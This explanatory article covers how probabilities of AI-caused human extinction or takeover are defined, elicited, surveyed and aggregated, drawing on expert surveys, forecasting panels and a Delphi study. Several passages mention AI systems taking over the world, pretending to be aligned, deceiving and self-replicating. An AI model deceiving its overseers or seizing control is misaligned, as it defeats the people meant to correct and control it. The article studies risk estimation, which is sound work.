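# Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe when the exact number is unknown

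## What is being estimated, and what a probability of it means

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. Many of them give that outcome a probability, informally called p(doom). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes the term as shorthand for a best guess. The Canadian newspaper L'Express, relying on a 2023 *New York Times* article, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with spreading it. The programmer was probably Tim Tyler, who used it in a comment on the web forum LessWrong. The term reached the general press in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

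In September 2026 one such figure made headlines around the world. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), backed him on X. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger as writing that AI "could kill all humans" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". CBS News dates the post to 9 September, while Scribner has the researchers speaking out on 8 September. The time difference between London, where CBS News reported the story, and San Francisco may explain the discrepancy. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* notes that the figure is Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's. He later added that the risk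 from today's models is low.

On 9 September the BBC programme Newsnight took the claim to Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning. According to NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* (2026), the presenter asked whether he saw a "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans" within a decade. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* has his answer: "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me." He went on to say that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, and that it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1 per cent. (NDTV's own opening sentence has him endorsing "more than" 10 per cent. His words endorse 10.)

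Two well-placed people roughly agree on a number, and one of them says that nobody knows how to produce it. Before asking how anyone could do better, it helps to define what the number measures. It depends on which outcome the speaker means, by what deadline, under what condition, and what they assume other people will do about the danger.

### Four choices that move the number

Scribner notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Participants in forecasting studies often estimate the probability of a global catastrophe instead, usually defined as an event that kills over 10 per cent of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years. An event that kills everyone within five years also meets this threshold, so a consistent forecaster can't give it a higher probability than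 a global catastrophe. Disempowerment can't be measured by the number of deaths, because AI systems could take over without killing many people.

Hinton has publicly given the same probability for three different outcomes. TechSpot quotes him giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI systems "will take over". In NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, from September 2026, he gives 10 to 20 per cent for catastrophic harm. A month later he gave the *Guardian* the same range for human extinction over the coming decades, according to the Chinese outlet DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. These could all be estimates only if he thought nearly every takeover or catastrophe would end in extinction. More likely he uses the range to convey that the danger is serious, and he more or less admits it. In DoNews' account he denies making a prediction and says that if someone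 told you a car had a 10 per cent chance of rolling over, you wouldn't get in.

The deadline matters just as much. Hinton was answering Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who had put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at zero. Hinton's range covers the coming decades and Huang's figure covers only the next four years, so the two don't strictly conflict. In a *Financial Times* column of 23 September 2026, the economist Tim Harford reports forecasts from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. The project puts the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050.

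A person can also change her ten-year figure without coming to think AI is more dangerous. Suppose she gives a 20 per cent chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity and places a quarter of that chance within the next ten years, which makes her ten-year figure 5 per cent. If faster progress persuades her to place three quarters of it there instead, her ten-year figure triples to 15 per cent, while her overall figure stays at 20 per cent. Hinton's horizon has shortened in this way. In Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026), he says he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or fewer.

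Estimates can also differ because some are conditional and others are not. Many arguments for AI risk concern superintelligence, a still hypothetical AI that outthinks the cleverest people. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 20 per cent if somebody builds superintelligence by then, and another puts it at 10 per cent whether or not anybody does. The two agree if the first researcher puts the chance of superintelligence by then at one half and ignores other routes to extinction, which makes her overall figure 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

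Conditions slip in and out in retelling. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports Hubinger's figure with the rider "without proper safeguards". The post as CBS News quotes it has no such rider. With the rider, the claim is about a world that fails to protect itself. Without it, the figure already allows for whatever safeguards people may yet put in place, and somebody who thought those safeguards had an even chance of arriving and working perfectly would need to believe in a 20 per cent risk in their absence to reach 10 per cent overall. (L'Express moves further from the source and gives the prediction to Coxon.)

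That rider belongs to the last of the four choices, the one speakers most often leave unstated. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to single p(doom) figures because they don't show what the speaker assumes about society's response. One person may give a high number because she thinks the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because he thinks it can but won't. The page recommends giving several probabilities, each for a different response by society. It also warns that if listeners mistake the second view for the first, high numbers could help to bring about a disaster that people were able to prevent. That warning is speculation about how the public would react. The ambiguity is real either way, and it matters because the second person's number is a reason to act,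 while the first person's could be read as a reason to give up.

### One outlook, several figures

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, wrote a short essay called *My views on "doom"* in April 2023. In the discussion below it, he explained that he had quoted some numbers on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them. The headline of Al-Sibai's article, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, shows how this could happen. The article reports that Christiano told the Bankless podcast there was perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover that leaves much or most of humanity dead, but the headline gives only the top of that range and calls the outcome an apocalypse.

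The essay separates the outcomes. It uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world and people failed to build systems that share human values or care much about helping humans. "Powerful AI" means AI that could make human labour obsolete, and "most humans" means more than half.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| Humans build AI systems that take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter ones that they build do | 7% |
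| **AI takeover, total** | **22%** |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die in the same period for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, total** | **20%** |
| Humanity ruins its future in that period in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| **Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI, total** | **46%** |

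The last total, 46 per cent, is 22 + 9 + 15. The 11 per cent for deaths in a takeover isn't added because the 22 already includes it. Christiano could therefore truthfully give his p(doom) as 11, 20, 22 or 46 per cent without changing his mind, though the highest figure is more than four times the lowest.

None of Christiano's four figures is an estimate of what Hubinger estimated. Christiano counts time from the arrival of powerful AI, so turning his figures into a forecast for 2036 also requires an estimate of when it will arrive. His totals for deaths are probabilities that most humans die, not that all do. The 9 per cent covers deaths he wouldn't describe as "from AI", even though AI had sped up the events that led to them. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from ">10%" and "20%" that Christiano was twice as worried as Hubinger.

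In the discussion below the essay, Christiano also estimated how much human response matters. His 22 per cent for takeover assumes realistic efforts to avoid it. With no policy effort, he wrote, he would perhaps say 50 per cent. A reader's figure of over 95 per cent assumed instead that people do try things and that their efforts prove insufficient, which comes close to assuming the bad result. Christiano still thought they really disagreed, since he felt he had little idea how serious a problem takeover would be, while the reader was confident that it was hard to fix. He also conceded that "no effort" was seriously ambiguous, because it is unclear where voluntary caution by companies ends and policy begins.

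### Probability for something that can happen only once

Hubinger's ">10%" is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. It can't be an observed frequency, because nobody has seen many civilisations build superintelligence and counted how many died.

One way to measure a person's credence in an event is to compare the event with a draw from an urn. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, some red and the rest white, and a person judges whether blindly drawing a red ball is more or less likely than AI killing everyone by 2036. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is more likely than a red ball when 2 balls are red, and less likely when 40 are, has a credence between 2 and 40 per cent. Their credence is the percentage of red balls at which the two events seem equally likely. For ordinary events, a bet can also measure credence. For example, a person whose credence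 in a candidate's victory is 10 per cent regards £10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the candidate wins. The urn works better for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on a winning bet.

Credences are personal, but some are better than others. The usual test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about one in ten of the days to which she gives a 10 per cent chance of rain. Her forecasts can be checked every day. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, tested experts' forecasts by having them define the event objectively and set a deadline, then waiting for the outcome. Harford calls this method "not wholly satisfactory" for the death of all humans.

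Waiting to see whether humanity survives is an unsatisfactory way to compare forecasts of extinction. Ann gives extinction by 2036 a 10 per cent chance, Bob gives it 1 per cent, and an onlooker trusts the two forecasts equally. If humanity survives the decade, Ann's forecast will have given that result a probability of 0.90 and Bob's 0.99. The onlooker's trust in Ann should then fall from 50 per cent to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48 per cent, a change of only two points after ten years. Extinction would favour Ann's forecast ten to one, but nobody would be left to score it. Harford sees some promise in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, which people can observe and score. Those scores help to the extent that small disasters and total ones have the same causes.

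Hinton also gives the missing record as his reason for caution. "We've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us," he told the BBC. There seems to be a tension, though, between saying that nobody can estimate the risk and calling 1 per cent foolish. The best reading is that 1 per cent is a confident claim, equivalent to odds of 99 to 1 against, which ignorance doesn't justify. A sceptic can reply that people rightly give far less than 1 per cent to plenty of disasters nobody has ever seen. That reply has some force, and the dispute then becomes whether the arguments about AI deserve more credence than the average scare story. Either way, the lack of precedent is no reason to favour 10 per cent over 5 or 30.

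Randomness in the world is different from ignorance about it, which is called epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier example of an urn with 10 red balls among 100, the chance of drawing red is 10 per cent. Suppose instead that there are ten urns, nine with only white balls and one with only red, and somebody has picked one without saying which. The chance of drawing red from it is also 10 per cent. But if one ball is drawn, looked at and put back, the chance of red on the next draw stays at 10 per cent in the first set-up and becomes either 100 per cent or zero in the second, because the ball shows whether the urn is the red one.

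Much of the uncertainty about AI resembles the second set-up. When Christiano explained why he wasn't more confident in either direction, he listed open questions such as whether training produces systems that only pretend to be aligned, and whether a model that learns to answer easy questions honestly will also answer hard ones honestly. Research could settle these questions, or at least narrow them. Some of the uncertainty is ordinary chance, such as which company develops advanced AI first and who holds office when it does. To the extent that a p(doom) reflects ignorance, it should change a good deal as evidence comes in, so a researcher who goes from 10 to 40 per cent in a year hasn't necessarily been careless. Some theorists hold that this kind of ignorance, like ignorance about a die whose faces nobody has seen, should be expressed as an interval rather than a single number.

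Christiano reported that his estimates also vary because his own belief is imprecise, which is separate from randomness and from ignorance about AI. He might say 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, normally without having learned anything. He advised readers to treat his figures as having "0.5 significant figures", so the second digit of his 46 and 22 per cent carries no information, and the first carries little.

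### Whose judgement the number reflects

In 2024 Hinton gave two figures for the same risk, one after the other. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes the first: "I actually think the risk [of the existential threat] is more than 50 percent." He then said he doesn't usually state that figure because other people think the risk is lower. He put a plausible number that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" at about 10 to 20 per cent.

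The larger figure is what forecasters call an independent impression, which is what a person believes from their own reasoning before giving weight to what others think. The smaller is an all-things-considered view, which is what they believe after giving that weight. Hinton can hold both without contradicting himself, just as a doctor who suspects a rare disease can reasonably lower her estimate when she learns that four good colleagues don't, without changing her own reading of the scan. But a reader who sees only one of Hinton's figures will misunderstand his view. *If Anyone Builds It* gives only the figure above 50 per cent, while Scribner, citing an August 2026 interview with CNN, gives only the 10 to 20 per cent, along with Hinton's comment that anyone who offers such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

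A person's all-things-considered view is normally the better guide for their own decisions because it draws on more information, but it can mislead when several people's judgements are pooled. For example, if five researchers have independent impressions of 50, 20, 10, 5 and 5 per cent, the average is 18. If they talk and each moves halfway towards that average, their figures become 34, 19, 14, 11.5 and 11.5. The average is still 18, but the gap between the highest and the lowest has halved, so an outsider would overestimate how far the arguments alone had led them to agree. If the researcher at 50 per cent is famous and the others instead move halfway towards her figure, the five figures become 50, 35, 30, 27.5 and 27.5, and the average rises from 18 to 34 without anyone offering a new argument.

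People who publicly state a probability rarely say whether it already takes other people's opinions into account. Hubinger's "personally" distinguishes his view from his employer's, but it doesn't show how much his colleagues' opinions had already shaped his view.

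## Asking experts for a number

Most of the people whose figures reach the news volunteered them. After Coxon resigned, the non-profit Palisade Research released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at roughly 50 per cent. DeepMind's Neel Nanda puts it at 10 per cent or more, which he himself considers absurdly high. Twelve such interviews can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and that safety teams were overrepresented.

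To find out what experts think the probability is, researchers have to choose respondents by a rule and ask them all the same question. They have done this with one-time surveys of thousands of people, forecasting tournaments, standing panels, and the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again. The results range from below 1 per cent to above 20 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions asked.

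### Surveying everyone who publishes

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The group's *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues contacted people who had published in the previous year in one of six leading venues, such as the conferences NeurIPS and ICML (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About 15 per cent of them, or 2,778 researchers, took part.

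Each participant saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the usual meaning of an existential catastrophe. The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a deadline. Participants could enter any probability.

| What participants gave a probability for | Answers | Mean | Median |
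|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause the outcome | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is one form of the second. Yet the bottom row, on loss of control, has the highest mean and twice the median. No individual gave contradictory answers, since nobody saw two of these questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held nearly the same opinions. Chance is a poor explanation, because the gap of 3.2 points between the means is more than two and a half times its standard error, and the 2022 round showed the same pattern (15.7 against 20.5 per cent). Mentioning a specific mechanism probably made the outcome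 easier to picture. Psychologists have found in other settings that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than the bare event it contains.

Limiting the question to the next 100 years had little effect. The median was still 5 per cent, and the mean was less than two percentage points lower, a difference that could have come from randomly splitting the respondents. Either most of the researchers who worry about extinction expect it within a century, or they didn't pay much attention to the time limit.

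AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, again belonging to people who had published in the six venues. About 10 per cent replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts had 1,580 respondents. For the general question about future AI advances, with no deadline, the mean answer was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled the 1,489 answers to all three wordings, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

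The median doubled in a year, but the mean is a better measure of how far opinion moved. For the general question, the mean rose by about two points, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People asked for a probability like this one mostly pick round numbers, so the median can stay at 5 per cent until half the respondents say 10 or more, and then jump to 10. In the pooled answers, 51 per cent gave at least 10 per cent, just over half. In 2023 the share had already ranged from 41 to 51 per cent, depending on the wording.

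According to Portfolio, AI Impacts cautions that its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the six venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and opinion may have shifted since they were collected. In December 2024, 34 per cent of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34 per cent said faster progress would. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them can't show how much opinion changed, if it did.

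### Tournaments and standing panels

A survey respondent may spend little time on the question, and she faces no consequences if her answer is wrong. Forecasting researchers try to get better estimates by giving people time, arguments to read and a reward for being right.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. Over four months, participants made forecasts, explained them in writing, and tried to persuade one another in teams. Rewards for accuracy work for questions that resolve within a few years but not for extinction by 2100, so the organisers also had participants predict one another's forecasts, which could be scored immediately.

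The median AI expert in the tournament gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent, about one eighth as much. The gap hardly changed in four months, although it would have closed quickly if each participant had moved halfway towards the group's average whenever they talked.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel was asked for the probability of an AI-related global catastrophe, using the common threshold of 10 per cent of humanity, under different assumptions about how fast AI improves up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is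 only a capable assistant to human workers by then. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median AI expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. The increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold, although both figures for that year are small.

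These are conditional probabilities, and to get an overall figure a reader has to supply a probability for each scenario. Somebody who thinks slow and rapid progress equally likely, and ignores anything in between, arrives at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 per cent by 2100. Somebody who gives rapid progress a 90 per cent chance arrives at 9.2. So two people can accept every number in the table and still differ by half as much again, purely because they disagree about the next few years of AI development. (Strictly, medians don't combine this neatly, but the sum is close enough to show the effect.)

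The institute also asked for the probability of a catastrophe on the same scale from any cause, and then calculated what share of it each respondent attributed to AI. With rapid progress, the median expert put the total at 15 per cent by 2100, and the median share for AI was about two thirds, compared with about 30 per cent with slow progress. It is right to calculate each person's share first, because dividing one median by another can mislead. Suppose three forecasters give AI 1, 10 and 20 per cent, and all causes together 10, 12 and 60 per cent. Their shares are 10, 83 and 33 per cent, so the median share is 33 per cent. Dividing the median for AI by the median for all causes gives 10 ÷ 12, or 83 per cent. In the panel's rapid scenario, the two methods happen to give the same result.

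The shares also give a rough idea of what the experts think faster AI progress would change. If the 2 per cent risk from AI in the slow scenario is about 30 per cent of the total, that total is near 7 per cent, which leaves about 5 per cent for other causes. In the rapid scenario, the total is 15 per cent and AI accounts for 10, which also leaves 5. The experts seem to expect rapid AI progress to add its own risk while nuclear war, pandemics and other threats stay about as dangerous as before. It is doubtful, though, that anyone can separate these risks cleanly. Some of the panel's forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Forecasters who think this will count an engineered pandemic as AI-related, while their colleagues may count it as a pandemic.

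### The Delphi method

Unlike the tournament, a Delphi study keeps the experts anonymous, so that nobody defers to a famous name, and shares their reasons in writing. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported on one such study. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland had asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to cyberattacks and misaligned systems.

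1. The researchers recruited people with at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They found them through their own database, referrals, professional networks and a public sign-up form. The experts came from 37 countries.
2. In September 2025 each expert picked the risks she knew about. For each one she spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm between then and 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who put 60 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic" was giving catastrophe a 10 per cent chance. She did this once assuming business as usual, with no new precautions specific to AI, and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.
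3. The researchers collected the answers and the written reasons, removed the names, and sent everyone the distribution of the group's answers along with the arguments.
4. In October the experts could revise their answers in the light of what they had read. In November they did so again.
5. The researchers averaged the final distributions. The mean number of points on "catastrophic" became the group's probability of catastrophe from that risk.

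The experts' answers are closest to independent impressions in the first round and are nearer to all-things-considered views by the last. Of the 272 experts, 214 stayed to the end.

Under business as usual, the group gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by late 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and self-replication. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0 per cent, followed by centralisation of power at 18.0 and competitive dynamics (the race between developers) at 16.6. With pragmatic measures, the estimates fell to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 7 per cent for competitive dynamics. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent, and none fell below 5 per cent.

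Experts rated only the risks they knew, so the number of people behind each figure ranges from 34 to 163. The 95 per cent interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent. That interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth.

The 18 risks overlap a good deal, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. But a cyberattack by an AI system with dangerous capabilities, released too early by a company racing its competitors, would count under three headings. If one such chain of events accounted for nearly all the probability, the total would be little more than the largest single figure, about 22 per cent. The researchers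 didn't ask for the joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

### A million deaths and 800 million deaths

The Delphi study's 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 is far above anything from the LEAP panel, whose median expert gave 1 per cent by 2030 even with rapid progress. The Delphi study's broader definition of catastrophe explains much of the gap. It included, for example, harm involving more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, as well as civilisation-scale damage to things that are hard to count, such as democratic norms or privacy. The LEAP panel's threshold was about 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths.

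The financial threshold of $100 billion is lower still in relative terms, at less than a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year. As the Forecasting Research Institute notes, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and five years at that rate would total roughly $100 billion. AI plays a part in only some of that crime, but an expert could still expect a "catastrophic" loss without expecting anything people would call a catastrophe. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion and raised it after a trial, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

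Axios reported a one-in-five chance of AI acquiring dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm "that could kill millions". Mass deaths are one way to meet the definition of "catastrophic", but the easiest way may involve no deaths. An expert who put 20 points on "catastrophic" may have been thinking of fraud, election manipulation or a pandemic, and readers can't tell which from the published figure.

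Lined up by severity, the estimates look like this:

| Outcome | Deadline | Respondents | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | AI experts on the LEAP panel | 62% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | Delphi experts, business as usual | 21.5% |
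| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years in an AI-related catastrophe | 2100 | AI experts on the LEAP panel | 2% (slow) to 10% (rapid) |
| AI causes human extinction | 2100 | AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 3% |
| AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% |
| AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | 10% |

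The last row breaks the pattern of worse outcomes getting lower probabilities. It includes disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, and has no deadline. Its respondents are also a different and much larger group.

The threshold can't account for everything, though. In the top row, the panel's experts gave a 62 per cent chance by 2050 to an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They thought that if such an event happened, there was about a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031, which implies a probability of roughly 16 per cent by then. This event should be at least as likely as the Delphi study's catastrophe, because it has a far lower death threshold and the same damage threshold. Yet the Delphi experts gave 21.5 per cent to a single risk out of 24, with a slightly earlier deadline.

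Some of the remaining difference comes from definitions. The Delphi experts could count intangible harm and add up losses over five years, whereas the panel's definition required a single event. They also assumed that nobody would take new precautions. But part of the difference is probably a real one between the groups. The Delphi experts specialise in AI risk, many volunteered or were recruited through colleagues, and each rated the dangers in their own area. The researchers acknowledge that all of this may push the figures up.

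### How the form of the question changes the answer

People give different probabilities for the same outcome and deadline depending on how they have to express them. The largest known effect comes from a sample of the public in research connected with the 2022 tournament. Grace and colleagues recount that college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Those who saw the odds of some familiar rare events as examples gave much lower answers.

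Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, so at that rate a person who says 5 per cent when asked for a percentage would say one in 20 million when asked for odds. A percentage scale leads people to answer in whole numbers, and many of them use 1 per cent to mean "very unlikely". People more readily say one in a million when they are asked for odds and given a list of rare events for comparison. That format isn't neutral either, because a list of rare accidents suggests that an AI catastrophe is similarly rare, which is disputed.

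Grace and colleagues think the effect may be weaker among AI researchers, who are used to numbers. They also point out that participants who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures, and infer that further examples of rare events wouldn't sharply lower those people's answers. That inference is rather weak, since people who already fear AI are more likely to have spent time thinking about it. Nobody has shown how far AI researchers' estimates of 5 or 10 per cent would fall if they had to answer in odds.

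Experts' answers depend on the format of the question. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 for the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the answers put it 17 years away. When it asked instead for the probability after 10, 20 and 50 years, and worked out the halfway point, the answer was 34 years. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the date from 2047 to 2116. The gap was smaller but still large in the December 2024 round, for which Portfolio gives 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Format can affect an estimate of the probability of catastrophe by a given year both directly and through the forecast of when such machines will arrive, since the danger depends on that date.

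Asking respondents to split probability across several outcomes also changes their answers. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100 per cent among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 9 per cent, while direct questions about extinction or disempowerment produced means of 14 to 19 per cent. The first figure should have been higher than the others, because "extremely bad" covers at least as many outcomes and respondents could take for granted that the powerful machines exist. Respondents may think about bad outcomes differently when they must also assign probabilities to good ones. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart accordingly give a range in the journal version of the survey, reporting that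 between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, put at least a 10 per cent chance on outcomes as bad as extinction.

Answer boxes can also push estimates in the other direction. An expert who has no idea how bad an AI risk will be may spread her 100 points evenly, which puts 20 on each of the Delphi study's five levels of harm, including "catastrophic". With ten levels, she would put only 10 on the worst. Psychologists call this pull towards an even split partition dependence. The Delphi experts clearly didn't all answer that way, because their averages differ between risks and fall when they assume precautions. Still, the highest averages are suspiciously close to 20, and a test with a different number of levels would show how much the format affected them.

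Offering ranges of probability instead of asking for exact numbers raises a related worry. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which adapted AI Impacts' general question and offered ranges as answers. Before the event, the median answer was in the range from 40 to 60 per cent, and the mean was 50.5 per cent. AI researchers in 2023 had given a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Rounding can't explain the difference, because at least half the audience must have chosen 40 per cent or more for the median to fall in that range. The organisers also point to the two years of AI progress between the surveys, the fact that the audience had chosen to attend, and the word "unimpeded", which they had added in brackets to the question. The added word may matter a good deal, because it suggests that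 nobody tries to prevent the disaster.

Survey results also look different when the question doesn't mention extinction. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. This is compatible with AI Impacts' figures, because a researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance when asked and still worry more about deepfakes.

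Sometimes a sound question is misreported. In its first report on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute presented one answer as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress. The institute had asked the experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the world, because nobody can measure objectively whether the world matches a long description. The average expert predicted that 23 per cent would choose the rapid scenario.

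Two experts can both answer 23 per cent while holding very different beliefs. One may be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23 per cent of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway, so her own probability that most of the panel will choose "rapid" is close to zero. Another may think there is a 23 per cent chance that progress will be so fast that everybody calls it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. A comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* credits the pseudonymous writer titotal with an important part in getting the mistake corrected, and quotes the new wording, which gives the figure as a share of panellists.

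The mistake affects how readers use the catastrophe forecasts in Wave 9. Combining the 2 and 10 per cent into an overall risk requires a probability of rapid progress, and a reader might use the 23 per cent. That would give 0.77 × 2 + 0.23 × 10, or about 3.8 per cent by 2100. If the true probability behind the 23 per cent is near zero, the overall risk is near 2 per cent.

### Turning many answers into one

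The Delphi researchers reported means and the LEAP panel's organisers reported medians, which is another reason not to compare their figures directly. The choice can make the result several times larger or smaller. Suppose five experts give an AI catastrophe probabilities of 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 90 per cent. The mean is about 23 per cent, while the median, the middle answer, is 5 per cent.

A third summary, the geometric mean of odds, takes more work. First convert each probability into odds by dividing it by the probability that the event doesn't happen. For 20 per cent that is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 1 to 4. The five experts' odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 4 and 9 to 1. Multiply them together and take the fifth root, because there are five:

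(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 1/4 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.065

To turn the odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves: 0.065 ÷ 1.065, or about 6 per cent.

The three summaries react to different things, as small changes to the answers show.

| The five answers, in per cent | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 5, 20, 90 | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| 0.1, 1, 5, 20, **99** | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |
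| **0.001**, 1, 5, 20, 90 | 23.2% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.1, 1, **2**, 20, 90 | 22.6% | 2% | 5.1% |

The mean is appropriate when the experts hold rival theories, one of them is right, and nobody can tell which. If each of the five is equally likely to be the one who understands AI, the probability of catastrophe is 23 per cent, mainly because there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 90. That makes the mean a natural choice for somebody who has to act and can't safely ignore the pessimist. But the pessimist supplies 18 of the 23 points, so if he misread the question or is a poor judge of such things, the mean is badly wrong. Changes in very low estimates, by contrast, hardly affect the mean, even if the optimist goes from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand.

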